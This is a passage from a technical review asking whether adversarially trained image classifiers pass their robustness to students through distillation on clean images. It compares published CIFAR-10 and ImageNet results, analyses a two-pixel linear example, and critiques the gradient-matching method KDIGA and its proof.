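| Student's clean accuracy | 85.6% | 92.56% |
| Student's robust accuracy at 8/255 | 21.69% | 5.97% |

The learning rate also starts at 0.1 and falls at the same points in both experiments. The main known difference is the weight on the true labels. The student that used them had higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, which matches the trend in the sweep. When Goldblum and colleagues gave their ResNet18 teacher and the true labels equal weight, their student scored 2.73%, even lower than 5.97%. The two papers' results therefore agree fairly well where their settings are closest.

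Shao and colleagues deliberately chose equal weights because they regard the true-label term as a standard part of distillation and critical for clean accuracy. They also noticed that ARD students became more robust without it but lost a lot of clean accuracy. Their conclusion that standard distillation fails is fair for this common mixture of labels, but it doesn't rule out a student learning substantial robustness from the teacher's soft labels alone.

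Even for the mixture, "fails" is a little too strong on CIFAR-10. Shao and colleagues found that the distilled student had higher robust accuracy than a normally trained MobileNetV2 at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255.

| Radius | Teacher | MobileNetV2, distilled | MobileNetV2, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.36% | 42.74% | 7.43% |
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 24.63% | 1.11% |
| 4/255 | 72.28% | 12.55% | 0.00% |
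| 8/255 | 56.68% | 5.97% | 0.00% |

At a radius of 1/255, the student kept about half of its teacher's robust accuracy, or 47% after subtracting a normal network's robust accuracy from both. The loss becomes severe only at larger radii.

The gap between 21.69% and 5.97% can't be divided exactly between label weight and temperature. If Shao and colleagues used temperature 1 on CIFAR-10, as they did on ImageNet, the temperature sweep suggests that this choice alone lowered robustness by about three points. However, temperature also affects the balance between the two terms, and neither group distilled the TRADES teacher at both label weights with everything else fixed. Even when the student didn't use the true labels at all, it gained only 38% of this teacher's robustness, so the labels can't explain that shortfall.

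On ImageNet, plain distillation transferred essentially no robustness. Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet50 onto a ResNet18 for 50 passes through the data, at temperature 1 and with equal weights. They then attacked 1,000 test images with a 40-step PGD. At a radius of 0.003, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the teacher scored 59.4% and the student 1.5%. A ResNet18 trained normally without a teacher scored 2.0%, a difference of five images from the student. The radius was very small, at less than 1/255, and the teacher had trained against perturbations of up to 4/255.

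The true labels probably contributed to this failure too. The student's accuracy on clean images was 66.3%, above its teacher's 63.1% and close to the normal ResNet18's 68.7%. But Shao and colleagues report no ImageNet student trained without true labels, and removing them might not have helped much. On CIFAR-100, Goldblum and colleagues trained a student on soft labels alone, and it reached only 1.30% robust accuracy and copied its teacher poorly even on clean images. A student could well have the same difficulty with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

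### Crops and flips

The choice of images also had a clear effect. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher into MobileNetV2 using different kinds of data augmentation, which randomly varies each training image.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.05% | 75.76% |
| Flips only | 35.39% | 76.24% |
| Crops only | 37.31% | 76.31% |
| Flips and crops | 38.21% | 76.86% |

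The original caption lists an adversarially trained WideResNet as the teacher, but this is probably a mistake. The last row matches the score of the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the paper's ResNet18 teacher to two decimal places, while the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet scored 5.46%.

Flips and crops together added about six points of robust accuracy but only one point of clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the student is trained on the teacher's outputs at more points. A crop usually lies outside the attacker's radius of 8/255, because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than that. The student apparently learns something about small perturbations from the teacher's outputs on quite different images. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher brought almost no further gain, with robust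 accuracy at 38.33%.

Flips and crops only produce new versions of the same 50,000 photographs. If they help because the student is trained on the teacher's outputs for more inputs, new photographs might help more.

### Copying a robust model with other images

Some evidence on this comes from model extraction, in which an attacker sends images to a network through its public interface and trains a copy on its answers. This is distillation without the owner's cooperation, with the attacked network as the teacher and the copy as the student. The attacker usually lacks the teacher's training images and has to use others.

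*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) reports the most optimistic result. Its robust teachers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) were ResNet-34 networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The students used a different architecture, VGG-16, and trained on the teachers' probabilities for up to 50,000 clean ImageNet images, shrunk to the right size. Robust teachers were somewhat easier to copy. With 15,000 images, a student of the normal SVHN teacher reached 57.17% clean accuracy, while a student of one adversarially trained teacher reached 65.39%. With 50,000 images, the scores were 84.29% and 85.72%.

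Khaled and colleagues also report that these students were as robust as their teachers, even though the students were trained on unrelated clean images. However, the test may have been too easy. The researchers suggest that the students did well because adversarial examples made to fool the teacher are less effective against a different network. If they tested the students with examples made for the teachers, the results don't show how the students would handle attacks that use their own gradients.

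An attack can succeed much more often with a network's own gradients than with a copy's. In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with PGD-20. The attack succeeded 31.25% of the time with the network's own gradients, but only 9% to 15% of the time with gradients from copies made by three earlier methods. Khaled and colleagues tested with PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method but not with AutoAttack, so their claim of equal robustness needs a stronger test.

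Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, attacked their students much more thoroughly and found that almost no robustness transferred through clean images. Their teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet18. The student, also a ResNet18, was pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, then trained on 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and evaluated on the other 5,000. The teacher returned only its top class (a hard label) in some runs and its logits in others. The table gives the results at the end of training.

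| Training inputs | Teacher's answer | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Hard label | 74.12% | 3.22% | 1.92% |
| Clean images | Logits | 75.84% | 1.80% | 0.36% |
| Perturbed images (ARD) | Hard label | 51.86% | 19.36% | 18.38% |
| Perturbed images (ARD) | Logits | 64.10% | 26.44% | 22.98% |
| Uncertain examples | Hard label | 71.50% | 29.76% | 29.12% |

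Li and colleagues evaluated each student at its most robust checkpoint, and those trained on clean images still reached at most 3.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They also trained a student with Knockoff Nets, which searches a large pool of natural images for the most useful ones to send to the teacher. That student's robust accuracy was close to zero under PGD-20.

Li and colleagues expected this, citing earlier work for the view that clean data alone can't produce a robust model. If that view is meant as a general rule, it conflicts with the 40.13% accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues obtained under PGD-20 when they distilled one ResNet18 onto another on clean images. Their student had ten times as many images as Li and colleagues' student, and its teacher had trained on those same images. Li and colleagues' student also started from Tiny-ImageNet weights, which may already have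 relied on non-robust features. Neither paper tested these differences separately.

A shortage of images can't be the whole explanation, since students trained on perturbed versions of the same 5,000 images became far more robust. But clean distillation may need far more than 5,000 images even if training on perturbed inputs does not. None of these extraction studies tested this directly by training a student only on a robust teacher's soft labels for a much larger set of clean images and then running AutoAttack on the student.

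### Inputs near the student's decision boundary

Li and colleagues trained their best student on what they call uncertain examples. To make one, they use the student's gradient to alter a natural image, within a fixed radius, until the student gives all classes nearly equal probability. The teacher then labels the altered image, and the student trains on that label. This isn't clean distillation, because the student's gradient determines the perturbation. But it shows how much the choice of inputs matters, since students trained this way reached about 29% accuracy under AutoAttack with only the teacher's top class to learn from.

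Data augmentation helped here too. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 29.12% with augmentation and 18.46% without it. Adding 1,000 of the teacher's training images to the original 5,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.88 points.

Yuan and colleagues used no natural images. Their method alternates between two stages. In the first, it uses a separate network to generate synthetic images that the current student assigns to chosen classes, and stores them. In the second, it takes some of the stored images and changes each one in ten steps that increase the entropy of the student's output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It then trains the student on the teacher's top class for each changed image. The method doesn't limit the total change, so ten steps of 0.03 can move a pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual radius of 8/255.

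On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 student reached 77.86% accuracy on clean images and 39.51% under AutoAttack, while its adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher reached 82.57% and 47.91%. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 19.30% under AutoAttack and the teacher 26.84%. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their inputs with uncertain examples, the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 34.41%, and with ordinary adversarial examples it fell to 27.89%. They suggest that their inputs work better because those inputs spread along the whole decision boundary, while uncertain examples gather where all the classes meet.

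Yuan and colleagues' method used 38.4 million hard labels from the teacher, on inputs near the student's decision boundary, and halving that number lowered robust accuracy by three to five points. Goldblum and colleagues trained their student on about 10 million soft labels, from 200 passes through 50,000 clean images. Under PGD-20, the only attack both groups ran on these ResNet18 students, Yuan's student scored 40.07% and Goldblum's 40.13%. Goldblum's student had the weaker teacher, so it kept a larger share of its teacher's robust accuracy, 90% against 78%. Soft labels on clean images can therefore transfer about as much robustness as nearly four times as many hard labels near the decision boundary, at least with this favourable ResNet18 teacher.

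## Why agreement on clean inputs does not fix behaviour near them

A student that matches its teacher on every clean image can be just as robust as the teacher or far easier to attack. Goldblum and colleagues got results close to both extremes with the same training method. Even a classifier with only two inputs shows how this can happen.

### Two classifiers that agree on all the data

Suppose every data point has the form $(y, 0.1y)$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each point is a two-pixel image with one strong pixel and one weak pixel. A linear classifier computes the logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the class from its sign.

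Suppose the teacher has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the strong pixel, and a student has weights (0, 10), so it uses only the weak pixel, multiplied by 10. Both give a logit of exactly $y$ on every data point, so no loss that compares their outputs on clean data can distinguish them.

An attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel against the sign of its weight, which shifts the logit by $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. The prediction can therefore flip once the radius reaches

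$$r = \frac{|w_1x_1 + w_2x_2|}{|w_1| + |w_2|}.$$

The radius is 1 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student. Any other weights with $w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 1$ also match the teacher perfectly on clean inputs. The teacher is the most robust classifier in this family, and the others can be arbitrarily fragile. For example, the weights (−9, 100) have a radius below 0.01.

The training procedure determines which of these the student becomes. If the student's weights start at zero and gradient descent minimises the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's, every update adds a multiple of the input, so the weights stay proportional to (1, 0.1). They settle at about (0.990, 0.099), with a radius of 0.92. This student keeps nearly all of the teacher's robustness, although the loss does not reward robustness. Other starting weights or another architecture can produce a much less robust student.

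| Classifier | Final weights | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Student that uses only the weak pixel | (0, 10) | 0.1 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.990, 0.099) | 0.92 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 5) | (0.50, 5.05) | 0.18 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), with a fixed layer that multiplies the weak pixel by 10 | (0.5, 5) | 0.18 |

The good result from starting at zero also depends on having only one weak pixel. With 100 weak pixels, each equal to $0.1y$, the same procedure gives the strong pixel a weight of 0.5 and each weak pixel 0.05. The absolute weights add up to 5.5, so the radius falls to 0.18, while a teacher that uses only the strong pixel still has a radius of 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the matching weights with the smallest Euclidean length, which spreads the weight over every pixel that helps. An attacker who can change all the pixels at once benefits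 from that spread. If the attack is limited by Euclidean distance instead, the student's radius is 1.41 and it is more robust than its teacher.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general result for linear classifiers. Their student starts from zero and learns from the teacher's soft labels by gradient descent with very small steps. Let $w_*$ be the teacher's weights, $d$ the number of inputs to the classifier, and $X$ the matrix whose columns are the $n$ training points. The student's weights converge to

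$$\hat{w} = \begin{cases} w_* & \text{if } n \ge d, \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_* & \text{if } n < d. \end{cases}$$

The student recovers the teacher exactly if it has enough points and they don't all fall on one line or plane through the origin. Otherwise, it learns only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the directions the data cover. For the single point (1, 0.1), that part is (0.990, 0.099), as above. More copies of the two-pixel data would never help, because they all fall on the same line through the origin.

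Phuong and Lampert also showed on real images that students with the same training loss can behave differently. They used 100 images to distil a linear classifier that has 784 inputs and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They then added random weights that did not change the output on any of those 100 images. The training loss stayed the same, but larger additions generally made the student disagree with its teacher more often on test images. They measured disagreement only on clean digits, but an attacker can exploit the same freedom that the training images leave in the weights.

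### When clean inputs do settle the function

Adding one data point off the line removes the ambiguity. On the input (1, 0.2), the teacher's logit is 1 and the fragile student's is 2. A student that also matches the teacher there must satisfy both $w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 0.2w_2 = 1$, and the only solution is (1, 0). Matching the teacher's input gradient would also work, even at a single point, because the gradient of a linear classifier's logit with respect to the pixels is the weight vector.

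In practice, the extra point has to be far enough off the line. The input (1, 0.11) also determines the weights in theory, but the fragile student's logit there is 1.1 instead of 1, a small error. Gradient descent on this point and the two original ones would correct the weights about 46,000 times more slowly in the poorly covered direction than in the main one. A student that starts with fragile weights could reach a very low loss by the end of training and still keep most of its fragility.

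Variation in the strong pixel has the same effect as extra points, and it also shows why soft labels can be better than true ones. Suppose the data are $(y+n, 0.1y)$, where $n$ is random noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The weak pixel now predicts the label perfectly, while the strong pixel predicts it only roughly. A student that fits the true labels by least squares gets weights (0, 10). The teacher's logit is $y+n$, which includes the noise, and the only linear student that reproduces it has the teacher's weights (1, 0). Both students train on the same clean inputs, but only the one that matches the teacher's logits gives the weak pixel zero weight.

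If the student's target is a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's logit and $1-\alpha$ on the true label, the student's weights become $(\alpha, 10(1-\alpha))$. A 5% weight on the true labels then lowers the radius at $n=0$ from 1 to 0.69, and a 50% weight lowers it to 0.18. Goldblum and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the label weight, though their drop was much steeper.

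If only one function available to the student matches the teacher on the clean inputs, and training finds it, the student computes the same function as the teacher and is exactly as robust. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights per class, so the 50,000 training images should be more than enough to determine it. But a neural network such as MobileNetV2 has about 2.3 million parameters, while one soft label per training image supplies at most 450,000 independent numbers, nine for each image. This count is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the original images alone don't determine the student. Random crops and flips help by adding more inputs.

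For linear students, Phuong and Lampert proved that more training points never increase the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. They expect something similar for nonlinear networks but did not prove it. Even for linear students, a smaller angle doesn't always mean a larger per-pixel radius.

The limit case also requires a student that can represent the teacher. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied students that cannot, because they receive only some of the teacher's inputs. They proved that in generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, such a student converges to the same weights whether it learns from the teacher or from the true labels. Distillation reduces the random error in those weights, unless the labels contain no randomness.

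A student in this setting would gain no robustness beyond what ordinary training would have given it. However, Xie and colleagues assume the teacher is the best possible predictor of the labels. A robust teacher isn't, because it loses some clean accuracy, so their result doesn't rule out transfer through soft labels.

### How far student and teacher can drift apart

A neural network's slope can change between training images, so even a student that matches the teacher's output and slope at an image may differ from it nearby. Shao and colleagues derived a bound that separates the possible sources of disagreement. It applies to any student and teacher, however the student was trained.

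Let $L_s(x)$ and $L_t(x)$ be the cross-entropy losses of the student and the teacher on an image $x$ with its true label, and let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of those losses with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $\delta$, each loss is a straight-line prediction plus a remainder:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \delta \cdot g + r(\delta).$$

The local linearity measure $\gamma$ is the largest absolute value of the remainder $r$ for any perturbation within the radius $\epsilon$. A network whose loss changes along a straight line has $\gamma = 0$. Subtracting the teacher's equation from the student's gives

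$$L_s(x+\delta) - L_t(x+\delta) = \big[L_s(x) - L_t(x)\big] + \delta\cdot(g_s - g_t) + r_s(\delta) - r_t(\delta).$$

The absolute value of the left side can't exceed the sum of the absolute values on the right. Each remainder is at most $\gamma$ in size. The clean losses are never negative, so their difference is no larger than their sum. This gives Shao and colleagues' result:

$$|L_s(x+\delta) - L_t(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_s + \gamma_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + \epsilon\,\|g_s - g_t\|.$$

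For a per-pixel attack, the norm in the last term has to be the sum of the absolute values, as in the formula for the linear radius.

In the two-pixel example at radius 0.1, with two-class cross-entropy, the teacher and the fragile student both have a clean loss of 0.31. An attacker can open a gap of at most 0.41 between their losses, with 0.30 coming from the difference in gradients and 0.11 from curvature. The bound allows a gap of 1.03. Most of the excess comes from adding the two clean losses, even though their difference is zero.

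Shao and colleagues measured most of these terms on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The teacher is the TRADES WideResNet, and the students are the MobileNetV2 networks from their robustness tests, trained with half the weight on the true labels. The first row shows a network trained without a teacher, which they compared with the same WideResNet.

| Network | $\gamma$ at 4/255 | $\gamma$ at 8/255 | Clean loss | Gradient difference | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
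|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.4 | 21.7 | 0.364 | 4.10 | 0.00% |
| Distilled on clean images | 6.0 | 10.3 | 0.218 | 1.96 | 5.97% |
| ARD | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.261 | 0.57 | 20.73% |

Clean distillation roughly halved both the departure from linearity and the gradient difference, even though its loss contains neither. The student's behaviour near the images therefore moved towards the teacher's, but much less than with ARD. The student distilled on clean images has the lowest clean loss of the three, but is much less robust than the ARD student.

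At a radius of 8/255, most of the room for disagreement in the bound seems to come from how the student's loss bends rather than from its slope at the clean image. Shao and colleagues report the gradient difference as a Euclidean length. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the sum of absolute values can be up to about 55 times larger, so the gradient term for the student distilled on clean images is between about 0.06 and 3.4. That student's departure from linearity is 10.3, about three times the upper figure. Slope and bending may still be linked in training, since a student that Shao and colleagues trained to match the teacher's gradients also had a lower departure from linearity, at 4.9.

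The bound limits how far apart the student's and teacher's losses can be, but a large bound doesn't show that they are far apart. If the student were an exact copy of a teacher with $\gamma = 3$, the true gap would be zero and the bound would still be at least 6. The measured values are too large to guarantee that the losses are close. The ARD student's departure from linearity alone is 3, and a rise of 3 in the loss is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 4%. Shao and colleagues don't report the teacher's departure from linearity or its clean loss on these images, so the full bound is unknown.

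The order of the rows is therefore better evidence than the size of the bound, but it also needs careful interpretation. When an attack raises a network's loss far more than the gradient at the clean image predicts, the excess is by definition a departure from linearity, so a high $\gamma$ partly describes the attack's success and only partly causes it. Smaller logits also tend to come with smaller gradients and a smaller $\gamma$, even if the network makes the same decisions, so part of the drop in $\gamma$ after distillation could come from copying a less confident teacher.

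A student trained without true labels, such as Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 with 38.21% robust accuracy, would be more informative to measure. A low $\gamma$ for that student would show that soft labels on clean images can flatten a student's loss without help from gradients or perturbed inputs.

### Soft labels that look like the true labels

In the cases so far, the teacher's outputs contained the information, whether or not the student used it. Some robust teachers' outputs may contain little of it. In the noisy two-pixel example, a robust teacher's logit was $y+n$, and the noise forced the student to rely on the strong pixel. A more flexible teacher could memorise its training points and output $y$ on each of them. Its soft labels would then contain only the information in the true labels, and its student would learn the weights (0, 10).

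Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet may be such a teacher. Its student, trained without true labels, reached 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points more than the teacher. The ResNet18 teacher's students that trained with 10% to 50% of the weight on true labels had almost exactly the same clean accuracy, and the WideResNet student's robust accuracy of 5.46% is also within their range.

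Adversarial training can produce this kind of memorisation. In robust overfitting, a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) hypothesises that the network memorises the one-hot labels (all probability on one class) of hard training images. Some of these images lie so close to a decision boundary that no network should be fully confident about every perturbed version of them. The overfitting did not occur when the perturbation radius was small.

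A larger network can memorise more. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* counts the CIFAR-10 training images that an architecture misclassified in all ten runs of the same training method, using the most robust checkpoint from each run. With standard adversarial training, the count was 8,360 of 50,000 for ResNet-18 and 2,608 for WideResNet-34-10, the architecture of Goldblum's larger teachers. With TRADES, it was 4,511 for the same WideResNet. The higher the count, the more robustness the corresponding teacher passed to its MobileNetV2 student: 86% for the ResNet-18, 38% for the TRADES WideResNet and 12% for the WideResNet with standard adversarial training.

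The match is suggestive, but it is based on three teachers, and the counts come from other networks with the same architectures and training methods. A network can also classify an image correctly without high confidence. Goldblum and colleagues don't report how confident their teachers were on the training images, or whether those teachers had overfitted, so the central step in the explanation remains an inference.

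The closest measurements come from adversarial distillation, where teachers with very confident outputs on perturbed training images tend to produce less robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* reports that a teacher's outputs are usually even more confident on clean images.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) cites a finding that adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than normal ones, even on clean data, and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) makes the same claim in its title. But a network can be less confident on average and still be nearly certain about the images it has memorised.

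The distillation temperature is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a teacher gives a cat photograph the logits 12 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. The soft label is practically one-hot at temperature 1, but at the temperature of 30 that Goldblum and colleagues used, it is 14.1% cat, 10.4% dog and 9.4% for each of the others. High confidence alone therefore can't make the labels uninformative in their experiment. The logits themselves would have to be nearly the same for every training image of a class, and none of these papers measured whether they are.

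Robustness also depends on the probabilities that soft labels assign to each class, not just on the labels being soft. In adversarial distillation, *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) replaced a robust teacher's labels with either a normal teacher's labels or true labels softened by spreading a little probability evenly over the classes. Robustness dropped sharply in both cases.

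Distilling the adversarially trained WideResNet on clean images it had not seen in training would test the memorisation explanation directly, because the teacher could not have memorised their labels. If memorisation is the cause, the student's clean accuracy should fall towards the teacher's 84% and its robust accuracy should rise. Using a checkpoint of the same teacher from before any overfitting would test the same idea on the original images.

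Memorised labels can't explain every failure. On CIFAR-100, a student trained only to match an adversarially trained WideResNet did far worse on clean images than one that also gave the true labels a 5% weight. If the teacher's soft labels had been close to the true labels, the two students should have done about equally well. On CIFAR-10, the student of the TRADES WideResNet had nearly the same clean accuracy as its teacher and showed no sign of having learned from something like the true labels, but it still lost most of the teacher's robustness. That result looks more like the two-pixel example, in which the student agrees with its teacher on clean inputs but responds differently to perturbations of them.

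## Matching the teacher's input gradients on clean images

In the two-pixel example, the robust teacher and the fragile student give the same logit on every data point, but the gradients of their cross-entropy losses at (1, 0.1) are (−0.27, 0) and (0, −2.69) respectively. The student's gradient is ten times as long and is nonzero only for the wrong pixel, so a loss that compares gradients would penalise this student without using adversarial examples.

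### How a student learns a gradient

Shao and colleagues built such a loss and called the method knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA. With $L_s$ again for the student's cross-entropy on the true label, and $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the two networks' loss gradients, the student minimises on each clean image

$$\lambda_{CE}\,L_s(x) + \lambda_{KL}\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S^t(x), T^t(x)\right) + \lambda_{IGA}\,\|g_s(x) - g_t(x)\|_2 .$$

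The first two terms are those of ordinary distillation, and each has a weight of 0.5 in all the experiments. The third is the Euclidean length of the difference between the student's and teacher's input gradients.

For each batch, both networks classify the clean images, and a backward pass through each one gives its gradient. The teacher's gradient is a fixed target. The student's gradient depends on its weights $\theta$, so the update has to account for how each weight changes that gradient, which requires the derivative of a derivative:

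$$\nabla_\theta \|g_s-g_t\|_2 = \left(\frac{\partial g_s}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{g_s-g_t}{\|g_s-g_t\|_2}.$$

For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the matrix $\partial g_s/\partial\theta$ would have 3,072 rows and about 2.3 million columns, or about seven billion entries. Double backpropagation avoids building this matrix by running another backward pass through the calculation that produced $g_s$, which gives the required product with the matrix directly.

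Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the computation needed for a simpler method that only penalises the size of a network's own gradient. It took 5 passes through the network per batch, compared with 2 for normal training and 8 for adversarial training with three-step PGD. The measured times were 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds respectively. KDIGA adds a forward and a backward pass through the teacher, which must be repeated each time an image comes up because the crops are random. With a WideResNet teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, the two teacher passes may well take more computation than all of the student's passes.

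### Gradients as a substitute for noisy copies

The idea of copying derivatives is older than its use for adversarial robustness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, connected it to ordinary distillation. The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives, one for each pair of output and pixel. If random Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ perturbs each pixel, and both networks are nearly linear over that distance, then

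$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\sum_i \left(T_i(x+\xi)-S_i(x+\xi)\right)^2 \approx \sum_i \left(T_i(x)-S_i(x)\right)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i \|\nabla_x T_i(x)-\nabla_x S_i(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $T_i$ and $S_i$ are the two networks' outputs for class $i$. Matching outputs and Jacobians at the clean image is therefore roughly the same as matching outputs on infinitely many noisy copies of it.

Gradients are a more efficient way to get this information. Comparing the networks on one noisy copy of an image tests a single random direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, while the gradient covers every direction at once. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) similarly argues that Gaussian noise mostly moves an image in directions where natural images don't vary. Its method perturbs the inputs in directions taken from the teacher's Jacobian, so it is not a clean-input method in the sense used here.

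Computing the full Jacobian requires a separate backward pass for every class, which takes a lot of compute with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore matched the gradient of only one output, usually that of the correct class. They found that Jacobian penalties improved distillation and robustness to random noise, which is a much milder test than an adversarial attack.

### The proof that robustness carries over

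Shao and colleagues also prove that if no perturbation within some radius changes the teacher's prediction on any data point, then none changes the prediction of a perfect KDIGA student (Proposition 1). A perfect student has a loss of exactly zero on every data point. The proof also assumes that both networks are linear within that radius.

If the loss is zero, the two networks have the same outputs and the same loss gradients. According to the proof, every class score then has the same gradient in both networks. Two linear functions with the same value and slope at a point are identical, so student and teacher would agree on every perturbed image within the radius.

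The first problem is the zero loss, which requires each of the three terms to be zero because none can be negative. Cross-entropy is zero only if the student gives the true label a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. Zero divergence then requires the teacher to give the true label a probability of 1 as well, even on training images that it gets wrong.

A nearly perfect student doesn't rescue the argument. With $z_k$ for the logits, $p_k$ for the probabilities and $y$ for the true label, the loss gradient is

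$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_k).$$

As the probability of the true label approaches 1, all the other $p_k$ approach zero, and so does the loss gradient. Two networks that both give the true label probability 1 therefore have matching loss gradients, even if their logits have different input gradients. The proof excludes this case by requiring the probabilities to differ from the one-hot label, but that contradicts its assumption of zero cross-entropy, which makes them equal.

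Dropping the true-label term removes the contradiction. With two classes, the sum above has a single term and the proof works. With ten classes, the loss gradient fixes only one weighted sum of nine slopes, so the individual slopes can still differ greatly between teacher and student. Suppose both networks give a photograph 60% cat, 20% dog and 20% truck, and one pixel has no effect on the teacher. In the student, raising that pixel lowers cat's lead over dog by 50 logits per unit and raises its lead over truck at the same rate. These effects cancel in the loss gradient, so it is zero for that pixel in both networks. Cat leads dog by 1.10 logits, so raising the pixel by 0.022, or 5.6/255, switches the student's prediction to dog while the teacher's stays the same.

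A weaker statement does survive. Write $m_k = z_y - z_k$ for the lead of the true class over class $k$. For any perturbation $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel,

$$m_k^s(x+\delta) \ge m_k^t(x+\delta) - |m_k^s(x)-m_k^t(x)| - \epsilon\,\|\nabla m_k^s(x)-\nabla m_k^t(x)\|_1 - r,$$

where $r$ is a bound on the combined curvature of the two networks. The student stays correct as long as the teacher's lead under attack is larger than the three subtracted terms. This needs no zero losses, but it does need the student to match the slope of every lead and not just their weighted sum.

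It also needs $r$ to be small. In a later workshop version of their paper, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), Shao and colleagues acknowledge that local linearity doesn't necessarily hold. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, consist of linear pieces, but these pieces aren't guaranteed to extend as far as 8/255. Robustness on test images is a further assumption, since the student trains only on the training images.

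### KDIGA on CIFAR-10

We can therefore conclude little about real students from the proof, and the evidence for KDIGA comes from its experiments. On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues used the same teacher, student and label weights as in their plain-distillation baseline. The last two rows combine KDIGA with ARD, one matching the gradients on clean images and the other on perturbed images.

| Student's training | Perturbed images in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, 1/255 | PGD-20, 4/255 | PGD-20, 8/255 |
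|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | No | 92.56% | 42.74% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | No | 93.03% | 60.68% | 30.16% | 17.81% |
| ARD | Yes | 91.65% | 80.35% | 49.49% | 20.73% |
| ARD with KDIGA on clean images | Yes | 92.22% | 83.29% | 53.46% | 25.85% |
| ARD with KDIGA on perturbed images | Yes | 90.67% | 81.82% | 52.58% | 27.50% |

Gradient matching tripled the robust accuracy of plain distillation at 8/255 without reducing clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues call the result comparable to ARD, which is fair at that radius, but ARD was 19 points ahead at 4/255.

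KDIGA still transferred only 31% of the teacher's 56.68% robust accuracy, or about 18%. Goldblum and colleagues got 21.69% from a nearly identical teacher without matching gradients, just by leaving out the true labels. The training runs differ in other ways, but giving true labels half the weight seems to reduce robustness more than gradient matching increases it. Neither group tried gradient matching without true labels, the obvious next experiment.

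The 17.81% is also sensitive to the training settings. The workshop version gives 25.35% for the same pair of networks, using a gradient weight one tenth as large and 150 passes through the data instead of 200.

The choice of attack is a bigger worry. In an appendix to the workshop version, Shao and colleagues report that the robustness from KDIGA alone holds only against first-order attacks such as PGD, and that the students remain vulnerable to AutoAttack. They give no AutoAttack score for the CIFAR-10 student in the table, so its true robust accuracy could be well below 17.81%. To fix the problem, they trained another student on images perturbed by a single gradient step, which is no longer clean distillation. That student reached 41.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

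### KDIGA on ImageNet

Shao and colleagues report AutoAttack results for ImageNet, with radii on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A radius of 0.003 is 0.77/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and 0.01 is 2.55/255. The usual ImageNet radius is 4/255, which was also used to train the ResNet50 teacher. In the workshop version, Shao and colleagues say that 0.001 and 0.003 are too small for a practical evaluation.

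| Radius | Teacher: ResNet50, adversarial | Student: ResNet18, KDIGA | Student: ViT-S, KDIGA | ResNet18, normal | ViT-S, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% | 54.2% | 77.7% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| 0.001 (0.26/255) | 47.5% | 45.9% | 65.3% | 14.3% | 48.1% |
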